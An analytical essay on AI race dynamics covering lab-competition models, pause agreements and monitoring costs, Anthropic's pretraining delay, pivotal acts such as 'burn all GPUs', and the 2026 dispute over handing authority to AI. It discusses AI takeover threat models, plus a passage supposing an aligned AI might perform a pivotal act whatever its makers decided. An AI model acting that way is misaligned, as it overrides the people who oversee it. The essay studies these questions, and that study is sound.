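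The number of companies also matters. Two racing labs would put only 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 per cent risk, while four would race as fast as they could and face an 81 per cent risk. Gan agrees with Armstrong and his co-authors that fewer competitors are usually safer. So a government that allowed two of three labs to merge might reduce the risk about as much as nearly total restraint by one lab would, without relying on any lab's generosity. This assumes that the merger doesn't provoke a reaction from anyone the model leaves out.

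### How much the numbers can bear

All of these figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example" while explaining how a regulator might set a limit on risk. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest for the prize to produce that result. The racing side of the comparison is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates what a common rule would do from the same starting point.

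If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, so the benefit falls from 69 percentage points to 21. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't choose the assumed pace however strong the contest is. The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers along the way and never change their research share in response to news.

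The 69 months would also be hard for any government to sustain. If the common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best such rule lowers the risk only to 47 per cent. Most of the rule's benefit comes from the years after that. This is a serious problem for citing the 6 per cent as the likely result of regulation, because a government has to keep its rule in force for almost six years to achieve it.

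The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. A company that slows down alone bears the full disadvantage of doing so but removes only part of the danger, and this would be true at almost any level of risk high enough to worry about. How much it gains depends on how many others are still racing and how they respond.

### Two countries instead of three companies

Gan's company model has no foreign rival. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), uses the same account of the takeoff period, but its players are two countries, a leader and a follower, and each country's companies act as a single programme.

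The follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and through diffusion, picking up ideas developed in the leading country. At first, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy as the gap closes and has to rely on its own much slower research, so it needs 12 months to make up the six-month gap. Gan again took the six months and the 12 months from AI Futures Project, and worked backwards from them to the 81 per cent.

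This lets the leader stop for up to a year and spend the time on safety research without being overtaken, which reduces the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. But the leader can't adopt the 69-month rule from the company model, because with capability research at 0.06 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months. The smallest constant share for capability research that keeps the leader ahead to the finish is 0.85 per cent, and the global risk is then still 72 per cent, most of it from the follower's AI. If the leader speeds up to 2.5 per cent, the risk drops to 57 per cent. So in this model, a country determined to stay ahead can raise the global risk by going too slowly.

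Some domestic rules do more harm than good:

| Rule in the leading country | Risk if only that country develops AI | Global risk if a follower is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% |
| A ceiling on each month's risk | 65% | 97% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 68% | 87% |
| A common rule of 0.06 per cent research | 6% | Follower overtakes after about 13.6 months |

The ceiling and the ban on newer models both slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, so the follower, which has taken fewer precautions, catches up then. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly works better. When 5 per cent of computing power goes to capability research and 25 per cent to safety throughout the period, the global risk is 41 per cent.

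These results bear on actual proposals. The second rule is the same kind of measure as Amodei's waiting period, and AI Futures Project called an enforced limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system of regulation. By December 2026 the group had more doubts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) preferred capping the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Gan's calculation gives some support to this preference.

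It gives less support to the idea that waiting periods are harmful. The 97 and 87 per cent figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to defend everyone. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, full speed and the ceiling each give a 99 per cent risk, and the ban on newer models gives 97. The follower in these simulations also races along a fixed path whatever the leader does, but AI Futures Project thinks China might respond to American regulation by regulating as well.

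Gan also asks how long two governments could keep an agreement to pause. Each can comply or secretly resume development, and both pay for monitoring that might detect cheating in time for the other side to respond. More monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but neither government will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating.

The agreement becomes harder to sustain because chips keep accumulating during the pause. Computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. With Gan's numbers, the two sides can afford enough monitoring only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, so the agreement holds until month 18.9. It would hold until month 31.8 if monitoring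 cost half as much, but it could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards to hold.

Month 18.9 is less certain than its decimal point suggests, because Gan had no evidence for the value that each government puts on survival and on control of AI, and had to choose one. If the governments instead face the dangers in Gan's own simulations, the agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10. Before then, a race is so deadly that a country would rather wait than respond to cheating by restarting, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After that, monitoring becomes too expensive. The exact months are less useful than the general point that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate, even if neither country's AI improves.

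### Who enforces the common rule

A common rule needs somebody to enforce it, and Gan's company model has no such player. "The industry" sets one research share for all labs, and they obey. Companies that took the model's result as advice to coordinate would struggle to do so, because each lab there would gain by going faster than the rule allows. They might also be breaking competition law.

AI Futures Project mentions that companies could reduce risk together in small steps if outside assessors measured how much risk each company was running and all the companies trusted the measurements. One company could reduce its risk a little, then wait for the others to follow before reducing it again. The labs in Gan's model can't do this because they choose their speed only once. The group admits that this arrangement would be very fragile, because any frontier company could leave and set the others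 racing again.

A national government is the more obvious enforcer. AI Futures Project assumes that the US federal government would enforce most of its proposals, though it thinks a state government or an agreement between companies might be enough for some of them. It believes the federal government could order American companies to slow down today with essentially no preparation. The order would probably gain at most a year or so if China didn't slow down too, so a longer slowdown needs at least two governments. Gan's two-country model also gives 12 months, but that isn't independent evidence, because the estimate came from AI Futures Project.

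This is a good answer to the strong version of the company-centred view. In Gan's company model, most of the benefit comes from a rule that no company can impose on its rivals, and the 69 months it takes are more than the US government could safely impose by itself. Someone who accepts the model but expects no government to act should expect an outcome close to that of the race, with a modest improvement if one lab holds back.

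A company with a large enough lead might escape this. In the Armstrong model, once the lead is at least as large as the runner-up's enmity, the front team can be completely safe without anyone's help. This is the situation hoped for in many of the company plans. But leads between American companies are short. Gan's model also can't show what a company with an unusually long lead would do, because all three labs start level.

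Neither author models a government that wants the AI for itself, a possibility that Amadori thinks the field has missed. Companies that believed Amadori would have less reason to race each other. If both domestic firms were certain that their government would take over whichever AI came first, neither would have much reason to mind losing to the other. In the Armstrong model, enmity between them would then fall towards zero and safety would rise towards 1. In Gan's company model, the takeover removes the prize for arriving first, and without that prize the three labs spend 0.33 per cent of their computing power on capability research and face a 12 per cent risk.

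The companies would also have less reason to build the AI, and a government that wanted it would be unlikely to accept that. Amadori expects the state to race its foreign rivals once it has taken control. Gan's second model then applies instead of the first, and in it two countries at full speed face an 80 per cent risk. This is also the case in the third row of the merger example, where merging the domestic firms lengthens the lead but a frightened foreign rival cancels part of the benefit. Government control ends the competition between companies, but whether this makes anyone safer depends on what the government does next.

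### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026 Anthropic held back on its own, which gives a small real case to compare with the race models. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted his explanation on LessWrong. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

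He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, reported that in the group's modelling the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate.

Six weeks can become three days because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, with help from the AI models they already have, and the next training run benefits from this work. Gan's restrained lab goes much further and cuts its capability research almost to nothing for the whole takeoff period, but this achieves only 27 per cent of what a common rule would.

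One reader on LessWrong asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a new model and be spending the winter on the later stages of training anyway. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic had three unreleased models that autumn. Another reader replied that Amodei had committed himself so publicly that somebody inside would expose a sham. A third pointed to sacrifices that would be harder to fake, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

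Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model to help build the next one may matter more. Lifland estimated that if the policy stayed in place throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If the law required the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, the first delay would be about two months and the second about three and a half to five months.

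Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also ran AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and got similar answers. A 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. Researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly less capable than the new one. Gould and Bostock pointed out that these delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger. Both sets of estimates come from the same takeoff model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

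The six-week delay should be judged by more than its length, because Amodei's main purpose was to improve the model's security and alignment. Better security also slows down anyone who wants to steal the model. In Gan's two-country model, if diffusion to the follower is halved, the follower needs almost 15 months instead of 12 to catch a halted leader. Global risk falls by about four percentage points if the leader pauses no longer than before, and by about 11 if it uses all the extra time. One company's six weeks of work won't halve diffusion, but even a small part of that effect could be worth more than two or three days.

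The small effect also doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. Under Gan's formula, actually arriving six weeks later than two equal rivals would lower a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to about 31 per cent. This is a real loss, though "very substantial" seems a strong description of it. Anthropic would bear it even if its rivals did nothing in return, and they could use the six weeks to catch up.

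As one would expect from the models, Lifland concluded that international coordination was probably necessary. He welcomed the voluntary steps and most of Amodei's proposed laws, but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the United States' lead over China is far shorter than that. He wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

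## What the winning company would have to do next

Armstrong's race ends when one team finishes, and Gan's main results for two countries assume that the first to finish can end the danger from the other. Neither author explains how the winner would do this. This may be the hardest part for a careful company, because just selling access to a safe superintelligence would not stop a careless developer from building a similar system a few months later.

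The pivotal act is meant to fill this gap. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work, defines it very broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The bar is high on purpose, because researchers are tempted to call any useful work decisive. Curing cancer doesn't count, and neither does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and the companies kept racing.

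Some of Arbital's examples don't involve stopping anyone from building dangerous AI. An AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each about 27 years of working time per day. The copies could then take their time studying alignment while everyone else was still rushing. But the examples that matter most for the company-centred view are those in which the winner does prevent others from building dangerous AI.

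### Why Yudkowsky talks about burning chips

That version comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that humanity can't just decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expected that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that developers with far less computing power will join them later. If all the big developers held back, he argued, they would only delay the danger unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere.

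Building an AI too weak to hurt anyone doesn't help either, because rivals can still build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky compared such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

The winner needs an AI strong enough to stop the others. Yudkowsky's usual example of such a "pivotal act" is "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI models. He doesn't recommend it, because tiny machines that hunted for chips all over the Earth would be needlessly hard to make safe, and he thinks easier pivotal acts exist. But he expects all of those to be too shocking for polite discussion, so he picked an example he could disown. Burning all GPUs would take a slightly more powerful AI than a real pivotal act would, so he uses it as a rough guide to the power needed. He also uses it to test proposed safety methods quickly, by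 asking whether they could control an AI capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs.

He thinks most proposals fail this test. In his view there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning actions that would stop everyone else but that an AI could take while still too weak to be dangerous. An AI that can stop everyone else can also kill everybody, and its makers can't practise, because people would notice the first failed attempt to burn the world's chips.

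One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* thought that this approach replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one, and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. It's a good challenge, since most large changes in history had many causes. But Yudkowsky could answer that there was less need for such an act before, because no earlier technology let a single careless group kill everyone.

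### Whether the winner has to stop everyone else

AI researcher Andrew Critch strongly opposes planning for pivotal acts but accepts much of the reasoning behind them. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he agreed that if the first AGI is safe but the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction.

One of his readers questioned this, arguing that a safe AI could help people defend themselves, such as by developing vaccines against engineered viruses. It could also help rivals reach compromises, or deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people. Meanwhile, its owner's advantages in research and the market might widen the owner's lead peacefully.

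Defence is attractive because it leaves other developers alone until they attack, but whether it can work depends on how much warning the defender gets. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that quietly spreads microscopic machines through the atmosphere and then kills everyone within the same second. A defender who waited for that attack would be too late to stop it, so they would have to look for it in advance. That would mean watching a great many laboratories and data centres, including foreign ones, which is close to policing them.

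The defence also has to work against every hostile superintelligence, not only the first. If it had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of stopping all twenty if twenty appeared. But if the defence improved so fast that its chance of failure started at 5 per cent and halved with each new attacker, the total risk would stay below 10 per cent however many came. These numbers are made up, but they show that anyone who argues that companies can steer AI development to the end has to believe protection will improve faster than dangerous AI spreads.

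A growing lead would make that easier to believe. The winner's AI could do more research, earn more money and buy more chips than anyone else's, and the winner could stop publishing ideas that rivals could copy. The reader who suggested this later noticed a serious problem with it, since a cautious project may spend so much time on safety that less cautious ones overtake it. American companies have also kept swapping first place, so a steadily growing lead would be a big change from the pattern so far. If the lead did grow until no rival could threaten the company, governments would see a private firm pulling away from them too.

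The remaining alternative is to give the safety method away. Most developers presumably want to control what they build, so many would take a reliable method that required little effort to use. In the Armstrong model, teams skimp on safety because precautions slow them down, and a precaution that caused no delay would remove that reason. The alignment roadmap for a company in Plan C lists this as one thing to hope for. But such a method would not help against someone who wanted a dangerous AI, or who didn't bother to install it because they thought the danger was imaginary. It would also make a dictator's AI more obedient to the dictator.

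Together, these alternatives make Amadori's second step too strong. The winner may only have to deal with actors that refuse a workable safety method and are strong enough to get past the defences, rather than stop every other actor on Earth. That could mean a handful of projects instead of hundreds. But if one of them were another nuclear power's national programme, it would be enough to defeat a company.

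### Whether stopping them means controlling every government

A reader commenting on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked what the successful team is supposed to do after it melts the GPUs. The reader argued that every government would see the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild the chip factories and race again, more angrily than before. The reader concluded that the AI would have to be able to defeat all the world's militaries, and that the team would have to become a world government or win over the existing ones.

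Someone replied that the AI could avoid a war by using propaganda, or by releasing machines that did little except destroy chips and were very hard to eradicate. The reader answered that successful propaganda on that scale is another way to become the world government, and that people would invent chips the machines failed to recognise. The reader's answer seems right, and it supports Amadori's third step in the case of a company acting alone.

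Yudkowsky had considered the problem. When someone asked him whether the nearest authority would simply arrest the team and confiscate its AI, he answered that he couldn't see the owners or local governments of the big AI labs knowingly going along with any deliberate pivotal act. The nearest thing to an exception he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner doubted that Singapore could hold on to something that larger governments wanted so badly. Amadori's charge of treating governments as passive background therefore doesn't fit the person most closely associated with pivotal acts. Yudkowsky thought the political problem was real and unsolved, but easier than the technical one.

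A company could also work through governments, and it would need far fewer than all of them. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them, and the biggest data centres are hard to hide. If the United States, China and the main chip-making countries agreed to stop dangerous projects, they could stop most of them without controlling other governments. Unfortunately, the United States and China are the hardest governments to persuade. A company based in one of them can lobby it but has little influence over the other.

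Critch argued that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it gets to AGI. He hoped that showing these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible would persuade them to help regulate AI, so the company wouldn't have to act alone and by force at the last minute.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied by pointing to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Regulators had plenty of ideas for banning it and plenty of frightening demonstrations, but the world still hadn't banned it. Wentworth thought AI would be harder to ban, because its worst problems are less obvious than a plague and there is much more money in it. About a year later he admitted that events had counted somewhat against his view, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work. He still didn't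 expect a ban.

Another reader thought the comparison overlooked that gain-of-function research threatens people but doesn't much threaten states. A convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government might therefore get a very different reception. That is plausible, and it is roughly what Amadori fears, because officials who are convinced may decide that they should own such an AI themselves.

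Later in 2022, Critch described a more cooperative route in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. States and companies could each build part of what he called an AI immune system, with much better internet security and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Many institutions would install the system piece by piece in their own territory, in a "pivotal process". Critch thought this would be safer and easier than a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes the system on everyone, because nobody would have to fear one group changing the whole world at once.

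Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are, and that Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague.

Critch's example needs far more detail. But Yudkowsky's question assumes that enforcement requires a single ruler, and international nuclear inspectors have worked for decades without one. They did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb, though the world has survived that. If one superintelligence in the wrong hands could kill everyone, an AI agreement would have to work better than nuclear inspection has. It might have better tools, since AI could do much of the monitoring.

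### Critch's case against planning to do it alone

Critch objected to companies intending to carry out a pivotal act because he thought the intention would do harm years before anyone could act on it. He had met at least a dozen people who were serious about AI labs shutting down their competitors by force. He used "force" to mean hacking into rivals' computers and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them, or threatening to do such things unless they stopped.

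A company with this plan has to hire people who can tolerate it. Critch expected these employees to distrust everyone outside the company, which would lead other institutions to stop cooperating with it. As the team grew, its members would also come to distrust each other, since anyone who disagreed might be about to defect. In his later essay, he added that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might steal a copy of the AI and use it for their own idea of the greater good. If the team got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves, and a mistake then could be fatal.

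News of the plan would also spread as people changed jobs. Rivals would learn that the company was willing to attack their property, and they might fear for their own safety. Critch thought they would then race harder and take more risks.

He thought humanity should have ways to disable a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

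Wentworth answered that Critch had listed the downsides of planning to act alone without comparing that plan with the alternative, and that what matters is which plan is more likely to prevent extinction. He believed that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of carrying one out by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after accounting for other people's reactions, and that this outweighed everything else. He gave no calculation for this, and a pivotal act that a team manages to carry out can still go terribly wrong.

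Other readers cared less about founding a pivotal-act company than about what a decent company should do if it found itself able to act. One proposed a norm that good people who happen to end up in this position should act. This reader doubted that the norm would speed up the race, because bad people can seize power with or without it. But rivals and governments would also know about the norm, and they would have to treat every company that seemed well-meaning and far enough ahead as a possible attacker.

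Another reader replied that the companies already had so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter. Later events fit this reply fairly well, because the race became intense without any leading company announcing such a plan. The reply is less convincing about governments, because a state that mostly ignores a race for customers has good reason to act early against a company it suspects of planning to disable other countries' computers.

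One commenter suggested that a truly aligned AI might not let anyone else end the world, whatever its makers had decided, because that would ruin any long-term task they had given it. If so, a company could promise never to perform a pivotal act and still build an AI that performs one.

### "Then what?"

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen has asked people who favour an arms race with China what they would do after winning it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China and demonstrates it. Other countries then know that AGI is possible and have learned a good deal about how to make it, so they start racing in earnest. The Americans have perhaps a year of supremacy and millions of AGIs, and Gwern asks what they would use them for.

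Gwern lists some options for the winner. It could hack China's AI programmes as hard as it dared, or lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology with China to placate it. Or it could enjoy a year of very fast economic growth and wait for the Chinese AGIs to arrive. Gwern suspects that most people who want to race have not chosen an option, and that anyone who has secretly chosen one may not be in charge when the time comes.

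The parallel is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project carried on even after it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project, which removed the original reason for hurrying. The United States built the bomb first, other countries immediately wanted one too, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union first. Gwern remarks that such an attack might have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen.

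A company would be in a worse position than the countries Gwern discusses, because it has no military and no seat at the United Nations. Hacking a foreign programme would be a crime at home and might start a conflict that its government would have to finish. If it tried to license its model to the Chinese government, the US government could forbid the export. The only one of Gwern's options that a company can freely choose is to get rich and wait, but then the careless rival would still catch up.

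A common answer is to let the AGIs work out what to do. Gwern calls this unserious, because if the AGIs propose the same plans as before, the winner will still be unwilling to carry them out. That dismissal may be too quick, since AGIs might find easier ways for countries to verify compliance with an agreement, or a safety method that rivals would be glad to use. A year of work by millions of AGIs could change which plans are acceptable. But a company that relies entirely on this should at least say what it will do if the AGIs find nothing.

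OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers that nobody win. According to Euronews (2026), he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. Sharing it would ease the fear of one company ruling the world, but it would not address Yudkowsky's problem and may make it worse, because some of the people who get the technology will be careless.

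### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI once had a different answer to companies racing to the end. In its April 2018 charter, it worried about AGI development becoming a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

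In the Armstrong model, OpenAI's promise would help in two ways. The company in second place would drop out, which would lengthen the leader's lead, and the leader would no longer have to worry about a rival that hated to lose. In practice the promise had large gaps. OpenAI would have decided whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough. The promise also depended on one project being clearly ahead of OpenAI, and in a close race each company can tell itself that nobody else will get there first. Other developers, at home or in China, would not have been bound by the promise, so the winner would have gained a helper but still had to decide what to do about everyone else.

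OpenAI appears to have abandoned the promise in practice. It published new principles in April 2026 that leave the promise out, and Euronews reported that the company would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) released a policy agenda stating that five core principles guide its work. Omitting a promise isn't quite the same as withdrawing it, but no competitor could sensibly count on OpenAI's help now. OpenAI dropped the promise from its principles after about eight years, just as competition at the frontier was becoming fierce and the promise would have been useful.

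### If nobody can control the result

All these plans assume that the winner has an AI that does what it wants. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page in the book's online supplement, flatly rejects the idea of making sure the good guys have the lead. It argues that current methods don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, which humanity can't rely on when one error is fatal. It therefore makes no difference who builds superintelligence, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

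The page compares AI developers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl. Scientists understood the Chernobyl reactor well in theory, and its operators had safety manuals, though they neglected them. AI developers have no such manuals because nobody understands the inside of their systems well enough to write them.

This objection is more basic than Amadori's. He asks what would happen to the good company after it won, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there would be no winner. Their conclusion depends on how hard alignment is. If it's close to impossible with today's methods, good intentions won't help once a company starts building. If it's merely difficult, a developer that takes an extra year over it may well succeed where a hasty one fails, so it matters a great deal who is ahead. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, good intentions could still matter, because a well-meaning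 company might look at its own evidence and refuse to go on.

Their remedy also differs from the one people usually associate with Yudkowsky. In 2022 he replied to Critch that he should first get gain-of-function research banned, which would be much easier. The supplement to the 2025 book is more hopeful about governments. It says that stopping isn't impossible, might not even be very hard, and mainly requires world leaders to realise the danger. If that is correct, no company needs to perform a pivotal act.

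### The November 2026 dispute over handing power to AI

If the AI does what its makers want, they might let it govern. AI companies quarreled openly over this idea in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A product slide from several years earlier, revealed during a lawsuit, had described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

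Mills also reviewed Amodei's past statements. In February 2026, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", although society would need time to adapt. That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had mentioned a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

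Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". At a Harvard lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it would be good. All three work for Anthropic's competitors, but the view they describe does exist. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quoted an employee of a big AI lab who didn't want people to live under an AI god, but who saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone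 dying.

Amodei responded the day the Axios report came out. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he wrote that he did not believe humans should "surrender human free will" to AI systems and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. In his view, AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and society should never trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

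Most of those remarks fit his distinction between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do particular jobs. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, his examples of jobs were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought more independence for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save a lot of lives.

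The distinction is reasonable for cars and drugs, but much harder to apply to what a winning company would need its AI to do. Suppose the AI watches the world's data centres for dangerous projects and has to shut one down within minutes. This is a particular, life-critical job, so by Amodei's February remark people should want to turn it over. The job also includes deciding who may build what, which is very close to governing. A democratic vote to set up the system would help, but the people in charge might still have no time to overrule the AI in any given case.

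Williams (2026) disputed the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, though Teslo had moved to San Francisco only weeks earlier and this support is hard to estimate. If the public dislikes the idea as much as Williams believes, a company known to favour it would find it even harder to get a government's consent.

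Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, along with a requirement to prove that safeguards are sufficient before anyone passes each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That's a little harsh, since a threshold that blocked progress would be a limit. But Altman and Brockman described the limits as "evolving", so a company could stay within them and still build superintelligence.

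Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged that the companies have nothing better to offer than a handover, though they know people don't want one. The alternatives he had seen were either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knew of that avoided both a handover and something equally bad was not to build superintelligent AI. A single company can't carry out that plan, because its competitors can still build it.

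## Why researchers join the developer they trust

Amadori criticises joining an AI company to help the "good guys" win or to have influence inside it. People who have publicly explained their own moves also give other reasons, some of which would still make sense if a government eventually took over.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is a frank account of one researcher's decision to join a developer. Joe Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, where he came to lead a team that investigated big questions about AI. He left to help Anthropic design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He joined because he thought it might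 still be the place where he could help most, though he wasn't sure he was right.

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives the recommendation "it's complicated" in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last major revision August 2024). It thinks that some readers could do more good at a frontier developer than anywhere else, but that some jobs there might be extremely harmful. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president.

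### Helping the most careful company win

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, where he first trained AI to operate computers and later led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalled that he joined because he believed the world would be better off if the people developing AGI deeply understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them.

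The belief that the careful company needs to win can justify almost any job there, since an engineer who makes its training runs more reliable may help as much as a safety researcher. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning for a company that is responsible enough, but advises readers to avoid such jobs unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it.

The main objection is that most jobs at these companies speed up the race. 80,000 Hours thinks that building larger models, with more data and computing power, speeds it up the most, and that fine-tuning and applications matter less. In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a job of the kind that speeds it up the most. He joined the team responsible for Anthropic's huge initial training runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). If Yudkowsky and Soares are right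 that nobody can yet control what these runs lead to, it matters little which company hired him.

One reply is that somebody else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this weak, because a company presumably offers the job to the person it expects to do it best. An anonymous adviser it quotes gives another reply: about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds only about 1/6,000 to the total, and what that person learns could be worth more to safety. This argument works better for a junior researcher than for Karpathy. 80,000 Hours is wary of it because people can use it to excuse a great deal.

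A better reply is that slowing down now could make progress more sudden later. If chips keep accumulating while research slows, developers may jump to far more powerful models with less time to study the ones in between. This argument concerns when to slow down, but doesn't show that the careful company should lead.

Zarkesh came to think that Anthropic's speed had made its rivals more dangerous. According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the letter, he argued that competition from Anthropic may have pushed OpenAI and Google to focus more on AI that improves itself. He also thought that Chinese developers may have advanced faster through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. In Gan's three-lab model, the other two labs slow down somewhat when one holds back, which gives some support to his argument about OpenAI and Google.

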